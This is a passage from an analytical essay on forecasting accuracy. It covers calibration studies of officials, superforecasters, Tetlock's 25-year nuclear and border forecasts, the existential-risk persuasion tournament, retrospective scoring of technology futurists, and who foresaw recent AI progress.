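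A much larger study of professionals found nearly the opposite. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries attending military colleges. They made 63,130 judgments. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

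Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" to everything. They did know something, because statements they rated as more likely were more often true. But their overconfidence worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

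They also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%. A planning staff that asks only whether a rival will attack may get a higher estimate of the chance of attack than one that also asks whether the rival will hold back.

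Friedman gave a random group of officials about two minutes' worth of reading before they began, including a graph of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who didn't see it (lower is better). About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The reading is useful for correcting calibration, but it doesn't teach anyone to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and even the group that saw it did worse than if they had answered "50%" to every question.

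Different working conditions help explain why the Canadians did better than Friedman's officials. The officials gave quick answers to survey questions written by others, mostly about current facts. Only 2,546 of their judgments were forecasts, but they were even more overconfident on those. The Canadians had time, expertise in their region and a manager who would question a careless number, so their results show what professionals can do under good conditions. Senior leaders who make decisions quickly may be closer to Friedman's officials, whose results show how poor first guesses can be.

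### Skill, effort and the choice of questions

The intelligence agency chose the tournament's questions, so the researchers could not have picked ones that suited their forecasters. But forecasters chose which questions to answer, and comparing people on the same question doesn't fully correct for that. Someone who follows Greek politics closely can answer the questions about Greece and skip the rest. Such selection is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' lead, because in the second year they answered 95 questions on average, against 61 for members of ordinary teams.

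Effort is harder to dismiss as an explanation for superforecasters' accuracy. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Scores were averaged over time, so someone who checked the news every day and adjusted their numbers would beat an equally perceptive person who answered only once. Updating was the strongest single correlate of accuracy and on its own accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

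Frequent updating is only part of the explanation. When Mellers, Stone and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the benefit of updating disappeared, as expected, but intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork still predicted accuracy. The superforecasters' lead in the first week also suggests that more than updating is involved. Diligence is valuable in an analyst, but it improves tournament results partly because news keeps arriving before the question closes. A government that commits itself to a fifteen-year alliance can follow the news just as closely but may be unable to reverse its decision.

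Even the best methods fail on individual questions. A tournament question from September 2011 was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate for such a period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained individuals.

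The scores also give every question equal weight. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts whose only mistake was to miss World War III should not expect public praise. A forecaster could earn a high average from dozens of correct calls on bond yields and elections, which is some evidence of good judgment, but not of the kind a head of government needs most.

There is strong evidence that some people forecast better than others on questions that close within about a year, and that they do so across regions and for at least two years. Observers can begin to identify them after a couple of dozen questions. But the tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. None of these results shows that the same people would forecast better than others over a decade, when there is more time for surprises and less of today's news is relevant.

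Detection would also be slower. If luck and skill mattered in the same proportions as in the tournament, the record of the strategist described above, who has seen 20 results by age 60, would have a reliability of about 0.55. That is probably optimistic, because luck is likely to matter more over ten years than over a hundred days.

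## Does forecasting skill last over five to twenty-five years?

Few people have written down probabilities, waited ten years or more, and scored them. Scholars disagree about how well such forecasts would do. Tetlock and colleagues call the two camps radical sceptics and moderate meliorists.

Sceptics believe that the effects of small, unnoticeable events compound and change the course of history, that nobody can tell whether other forces will reverse those changes, and that experts who seem far-sighted have merely been lucky. Meliorists agree that accuracy declines the further ahead people forecast, but think it declines faster in some subjects than in others. They compare a good forecaster to a structural engineer, who can estimate how much the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations affect the risk that a house will slide down a hill, but can't say when it will happen. If they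 are right, some things should be predictable even 25 years ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock could test this with forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to the research behind *Expert Political Judgment*. He had asked small groups of people for estimates that nobody could fully check until 2022.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

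Few of them were specialists, and the rest were highly educated generalists. In 1988, four people said a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, 11 said they had written about nuclear proliferation, and nine about secession, civil war or border disputes.

The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a sporting chance, but they left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. Over 25 years, the answer was yes to 9 of the 40 border questions, compared with 5 of the 42 nuclear ones. The table gives average Brier scores, with two simple rules for comparison:

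| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Others | Always the base rate | Always no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
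| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Proliferation specialists had an average score of 0.034 over the three horizons, and everyone else had 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and everyone else 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The proliferation specialists were better at telling which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. Events they rated above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

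Tetlock and his co-authors suspect that answering a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' insight: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, force or aid could make it stop. They suggest that specialists had no such advantage on borders because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results, and with only two subjects, many other explanations would fit.

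The study compares people who knew a subject with people who didn't, so it provides evidence about the value of knowledge but little evidence about whether some people have a general talent for forecasting far ahead.

### A handful of events

The specialists' lead on proliferation depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. They account for all ten cases in which the right answer was yes. There are ten because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, and about every country at three horizons. Pakistan accounts for five, and its tests followed India's within the same year, so anyone who understood that rivalry would have been right about both. The researchers calculated the reported significance level, below 0.001, by treating 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is.

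The researchers also tested whether specialists led only because of easy questions, such as dismissing countries like Sweden that any careful newspaper reader would have dismissed. Specialists still led on the three countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers, but that test favours anyone who exaggerates every danger. More convincingly, they also led when the comparison included countries that had caused serious concern but never declared a bomb, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya.

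Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Participants spent only about a minute on each country, though this doesn't explain the specialists' lead, since everyone worked under the same conditions. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so a 3% chance was recorded as zero, as were 65% of all cases. Expertise was self-reported. Tetlock and colleagues also attribute any long-range predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

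### How quickly did accuracy fall?

Error grew by about 0.005 a year on borders, where specialists had no advantage, compared with about 0.002 a year on proliferation.

Part of that growth occurs because more borders change in 25 years than in five, which leaves more changes for a forecaster to miss. Even the base-rate rule's error rises from 0.09 to 0.17. A fairer measure of foresight is the share of that rule's error that forecasters avoided. On borders, they avoided about a third over five and ten years but only about an eighth over 25. On nuclear proliferation, specialists avoided about two-thirds over ten years and half over 25, while the other forecasters' share fell from a third to a fifth. (The five-year nuclear results aren't useful because only one answer was yes.) These fractions are rough because the published scores are rounded, but they suggest that foresight weakened between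 10 and 25 years without disappearing.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to 100 years. Shortly after year 50 on the curve, border forecasters do no better than someone who always answers 50%, while proliferation specialists are still well ahead after a century. The curve adds little evidence because it is based on three horizons, and because always answering 50% is a poor strategy when most countries never change.

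### Longer waits or harder questions?

Online forecasting platforms have much more data, though little of it goes beyond five years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists. Predictions that resolved within a year had an average Brier score of 0.162. The 1,369 that took more than five years were more accurate, averaging 0.140. On Metaculus, a newer site with stricter rules, the users' combined forecasts were slightly less accurate for the longest horizons (0.169) than for those under a year (0.151).

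When long-range questions get better average scores than short-range ones, the difference is more likely to come from which questions were asked than from people seeing the distant future more clearly than next month. Suppose lower scores are better, and forecasts on an easy ten-year question score 0.05 at the start and 0.01 near the end, while forecasts on a hard one-year question score 0.25 at the start and 0.15 near the end. Accuracy improves on both questions as the deadline approaches, but the ten-year question still has the better average.

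The blogger niplav used data from the same sites to separate the effect of a longer wait from that of question difficulty. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and error was practically zero (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Longer-running questions generally received more accurate forecasts, but on any given question, earlier forecasts were generally less accurate than later ones. So a longer wait does make forecasting harder, but the overall correlation doesn't show this because the longer-running questions were easier.

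Young platforms also have a selection problem. Metaculus opened in 2015, so an analysis done in its first few years could include a ten-year question only if that question had resolved early.

On both sites, events happened less often than users predicted, and the gap widened with the horizon. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction formula to half the PredictionBook data. For horizons over five years, the formula lowers a 70% forecast to 49%. The corrected forecasts were still not very well calibrated. Tetlock's border forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting slightly too little change. Nobody has found a correction that suits long-range forecasts in general.

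*How feasible is long range forecasting*, a discussion of the Good Judgment Project's data, more optimistically suggests that the results are at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons. They may be, but extending a trend from such short-range questions to ten-year ones requires a lot of faith.

### The nuclear war that didn't happen

In 1997, Tetlock's 34 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Consistent answers require some arithmetic. If the risk is constant and the chance of an event in one period is f, the chance of at least one over T periods is:

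1 − (1 − f)^T

A 5% risk per decade therefore becomes 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, over a century. The table compares the forecasters' averages with what their own ten-year figures would imply if the risk stayed constant:

| Horizon | Specialists | Implied by 5% per decade | Others | Implied by 13% per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
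| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The proliferation specialists' averages are close to the constant-risk figures. The others raised their estimates much too little, unless they expected the danger to fade. Adjusting for time may therefore be a separate skill, and someone who judges the next five years well could still go wrong over 25 by neglecting it. But averages can hide inconsistent individuals. On the questions about proliferation and borders, there was no statistically reliable link between expertise and how closely people's forecasts followed the constant-risk formula.

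Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities, scored better, at about 0.01 against the others' 0.06 (lower is better). The ranking reversed when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, with the specialists at 0.85 and the others at 0.73.

The results on proliferation were more robust. The researchers and their colleagues judged only one alternative history at least moderately plausible, in which Iran acquired a bomb after 2008, and it would have slightly increased the specialists' lead. An arms race that also gave nuclear weapons to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya would have reduced the lead but not removed it. On borders, specialists and generalists would still have been about level if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent.

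For catastrophes, the paper recommends a logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose a war breaks out after one forecaster gave it a 5% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores would be close, at about 0.90 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores would be 3.0 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster entirely.

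### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Twenty-five years after those forecasts, a larger study again covered nuclear war and other threats to humanity. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated with others in their own category, and finally joined mixed groups before forecasting again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 and 2030.

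Specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Across all threats, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the results were too distant to embarrass them. They cite as evidence that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern also fits a consistent belief that AI will become dangerous only once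 it is far more capable.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The forecasts on those questions looked at most three years ahead, so they do not yet test long-horizon skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, even though the specialists were scored only on questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants were just 0.18 standard deviations apart. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants.

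But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Averaging had also helped with the 1988 and 1997 forecasts, and it helped most at 25 years. A government that wants a long-range estimate may gain more from combining many people's judgments than from searching for the best judge.

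The largest mistakes were about AI. These are the probabilities that each group gave to results AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
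| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million.

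On all six of these questions, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would explain both results at least as well as any difference in forecasting skill. The record of long-range forecasts about AI and other technologies goes back much further than this tournament.

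### Are accurate forecasters right about 2100?

The institute also checked whether participants with better short-run scores held different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The short-run record therefore supports neither the superforecasters' low estimates nor the specialists' high ones.

The correlations show who holds each view, not which is true, and the outcomes that would test the two views are still decades away. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same mix of opinions, their records give no reason to prefer either view, but one may still be much closer to the truth.

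The scores are also too noisy to rule out a modest connection. Suppose that luck on each question varied 16 times as much as skill, as in the Good Judgment Project, that everyone answered all 38 questions, and that errors on any two questions correlated at 0.2. The 38 questions would then be equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and the scores would have a reliability of about 0.22. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of that reliability, about 0.47. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would therefore show up as about 0.14, which would not be statistically significant among 169 people.

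Even perfect forecasting scores might not show whose view of 2100 is right if people who disagree about it expect much the same from the next few years. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Ordinary questions about benchmark scores may be poor choices. Rapid progress should worry someone who thought AI safe because they expected progress to be slow, but it gives no such reason to revise to someone who expected rapid progress and good safeguards.

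The outcome in 2100 may not settle the argument either. A forecaster who gives extinction by then a 1% chance gives survival 99%, and one who gives extinction 6% gives survival 94%. Survival is only 1.05 times as likely on the lower estimate, so it would be almost no evidence for that estimate. Extinction would be stronger evidence for the higher estimate, under which it is six times as likely, but no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

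*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range numbers are more like opinion polls than forecasts, because so many conditions could change along the way. A long chain of conditions doesn't always prevent a useful forecast. The structural engineer can estimate the risk over 25 years without predicting each rainstorm, because she has seen other houses slide down hills. There is no such record for human extinction, so the comparison with opinion polls is hard to rebut.

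### What would change either side's mind?

Both camps can explain away almost any result. Sceptics can attribute forecasters' success to easy questions or a calm period, and meliorists can blame failure on rushed conditions or a science that is still immature. Tetlock and colleagues want each side to say in advance what it expects, choose hard questions for the other, and commit to how far the results would change its mind.

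They sketch such bets using the gap between specialists and others, measured in standard deviations. Sceptics might expect no gap beyond five years, give or take 0.1, while meliorists might expect 0.20, give or take 0.15. The gap on proliferation was 0.40, an extreme surprise for the sceptics and a mild one for the meliorists. On borders, specialists did 0.08 worse than others, which fits the sceptics' expectation but not the meliorists'. With so few independent events, neither figure is precise enough to settle such a bet.

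The bets concern only the value of expertise, so they leave out whether the events were predictable at all. On borders, specialists and generalists both beat the base-rate rule, even though that rule had the benefit of hindsight. Border changes were partly predictable, but specialist knowledge didn't help predict them. In the 2022 tournament, the trend rule's success reflects badly on the forecasters, but the rule could succeed only because the trends continued. These results are much stronger evidence against the claim that the future is unpredictable beyond a few years than for the claim that some people are especially good at predicting it.

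Better forecasters could show how much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* (2026) discusses whether the best humans are already close to the limit of how well world events can be predicted. If they are, AI forecasters should level off at or slightly above human accuracy. Otherwise, they should become much more accurate than humans.

More evidence about individuals will come in 2030, when another batch of the tournament's questions resolves after eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists; superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The institute can then check whether the people who were most accurate in the first three years were still ahead after eight, and it plans to check again in 2050.

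## How have long-range forecasts of technology turned out?

People have published predictions about technology for decades, so some evidence about long-range forecasts already exists. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead to learn how far the foundation should rely on its own. He concludes in *How feasible is long range forecasting* (2019) that we can learn very little from those past forecasts.

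Many long-range technology forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Another from the same year predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or just more of the vaccines doctors already had.

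Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1967, forecasters expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline to show how hard the predictions were. The forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results.

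### What share came true?

Muehlhauser commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations population projections, NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. Mullins's team was able to determine the outcomes of 435 of them.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Mullins estimates that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time.

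Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time and forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time, but the rule is more lenient towards longer forecasts, since a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count. If an event could happen at any time over 59 years, as Mullins's estimate for random guessing assumes, a random ten-year forecast would succeed about 10% of the time (6/59) and a random 30-year forecast about 31% of the time (18/59). The ten-year forecasts were therefore much better than chance, while the longest ones may have been only slightly better.

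Random guessing is also a weak baseline, and Muehlhauser says he doesn't find it convincing. Many of the forecasts were about populations and other quantities that grow steadily, so anyone who extended the trend would easily beat randomly guessed dates.

Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. This fits the success of the simple trend rule in the 2022 tournament. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute, so they are weak evidence about experts in general. The experts' success rate was below Mullins's figure for random guesses, although she concludes that every method beat guessing. Her statistical test could not support that conclusion, because it could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing.

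*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher success rate. It covers 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, taken from five sources written in the 1990s, one of which was a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists graded the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

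The grading was generous. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested a complete prototype, offered the system for sale or used it experimentally. The prediction still counted if the technology had arrived many years early, which Mullins would have graded as a failure. Kott and Perconti also combined predictions that contradicted each other. For example, one author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform.

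The choice of documents also matters. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that found only 14% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of 11 years or more. Mullins's firm also carried out that study and used the same 30% rule, but 37% of the technology forecasts in her later sample succeeded.

Some technologies were much easier to predict than others. In Kott and Perconti's study, predictions about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar result for forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000: about 80% were right for computers and communications, but fewer than half were right in other fields. Someone who wrote only about electronics could therefore look more perceptive than an equally good forecaster who wrote about tanks.

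Both studies leave out important technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a "far more profound limitation" than any uncertainty in the grading, because a country that fails to foresee a crucial weapon may face an enemy that has it. A strategist would also want to know which technologies would matter most and who would have them first, which can't be learned from a list of technologies that exist somewhere.

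### Do some forecasters stand out?

Kott and Perconti chose not to compare their five sources, partly because it seemed unfair to judge a novelist on accuracy. Karnofsky did judge novelists on accuracy in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. In 2022 he asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation they owe to their stories rather than to accurate predictions.

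Arb searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right, leaving out unclear cases and near misses | Right, if those count as wrong | Right on difficult predictions, leaving out unclear cases and near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
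| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

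Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Asimov did better than Heinlein on difficult predictions, and a gap that large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time if all the predictions were independent, but they weren't. Many of Heinlein's failures were outlandish predictions about space travel, which may all stem from one large mistake.

Karnofsky also argues that people confuse inaccuracy with overconfidence. His example is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that included a list of 100 technology predictions. Kahn's biographer called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). About 45% of its forecasts were accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were claiming 90% to 95% confidence, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that being right 45% of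 the time about interesting questions is still useful. It is useful to someone who knows the figure is 45%, but a government that believed each prediction was 90% to 95% likely would have relied on it far too heavily.

Dan Luu, a software engineer who writes about technology, judged a different group much more harshly. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those who had made enough clear predictions. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames their habit of applying a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, human life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

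For comparison, Luu scored two people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about 50% on nine predictions about the software industry, mostly five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets. Luu thinks good predictors know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes, which resembles Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs. But Luu chose his successful examples for their success, so they can't show that these habits lead to accuracy.

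### How much depends on the grader?

Kurzweil's record shows how much scores depend on grading. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy and cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded the same list, as it stood when Diamandis cited it, and got 7%. He required a prediction to be true as written and left out those that were too vague to judge.

Even the same grades can produce different results, depending on how they are combined. Volunteers marked 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the individual marks, 12% were "true". But if you average the marks for each prediction, only three of the 105 predictions (3%) round to "true". Luu prefers averaging because volunteers could skip predictions, so some predictions received more marks than others.

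Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used AI models to rescore one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions the model identified matched ones that Arb had found, and seven of those received the same score, though the model generally scored more harshly. Differences like this could easily change a writer's success rate by several percentage points, but they are far too small to turn 7% into 86%.

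Luu also thinks Arb's grading was too lenient. One passage that Arb marked as right says that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which Luu considers impossible to prove wrong. But even when he counts near misses as failures, he finds that all three science-fiction writers did much better than his futurists.

The rest of the gap probably comes from whom they scored. Wikipedia's futurists became famous partly by promising enormous changes, while Caplan looks for people who predict such changes and bets against them. He bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won because Britain didn't leave until 31 January 2020. His perfect record shows good judgment about which bets to accept. But as Luu points out, someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is very likely.

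### Who saw the progress in AI coming?

Forecasts about AI test whether people can predict a major change. Most of those that can be checked so far covered only a year or two, so they aren't by themselves evidence of long-horizon skill, but they do show who recognised the change while it was happening.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated its speed. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

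The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

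In August 2025, Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most other forecasters on the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

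AI researchers haven't always been too cautious. About six years before ChatGPT appeared, 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". Researchers may not have become worse forecasters between the two surveys. Progress sped up, so expectations that had suited the earlier period were later too low.

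Someone who scored different claims could also conclude that people had overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five settled so far, one came true and four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and extravagant claims attract attention because few people expect them to come true.

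One group did forecast AI's test scores well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
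| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

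The forecasters had some help on FrontierMath, because a new OpenAI model raised the best score to 24% while the survey was open. Even so, they did better than Todd and most of his panel, who had several more months of evidence but gave lower figures for a date a year later. The median combines many judgments, though, so it doesn't show that most of the 421 were good forecasters.

These people had strong views about AI before they started. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They may have understood the technology unusually well, or just expected fast progress at a time when progress was fast.

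### Insight or a lucky worldview?

The same doubt applies to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known individual AI forecasters. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the next five years. Several of its main claims are clear enough to check.

For 2022, he described companies turning large language models into chatbots that people would pay for because they were fun. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a paid version followed within months. For 2023, he expected intense hype and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which was roughly right. He expected the hype to begin fading in 2024, but it didn't. He thought AI would not play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts until 2025, but a system built by Meta was already beating most human players in 2022.

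This is an impressive set of predictions for one person, and the errors include both underestimates and overestimates. But Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The essay also became famous because so much of it came true, so it is a selected case, like the lucky extremes discussed above. And many of its claims depend on the same idea, that larger models trained on more data would keep improving.

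His next major forecast is a fairer test because people were already paying attention to him. In April 2025, he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than humans within a few years. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, and cites an estimate from the authors' own organisation that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, as it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

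A second success makes luck a less likely explanation, but both forecasts benefited from the same expectation of rapid progress. If someone answers 20 questions about the pace of AI, and the errors on any two correlate at 0.5, then by the formula given earlier the 20 answers are equivalent to only about two independent ones.

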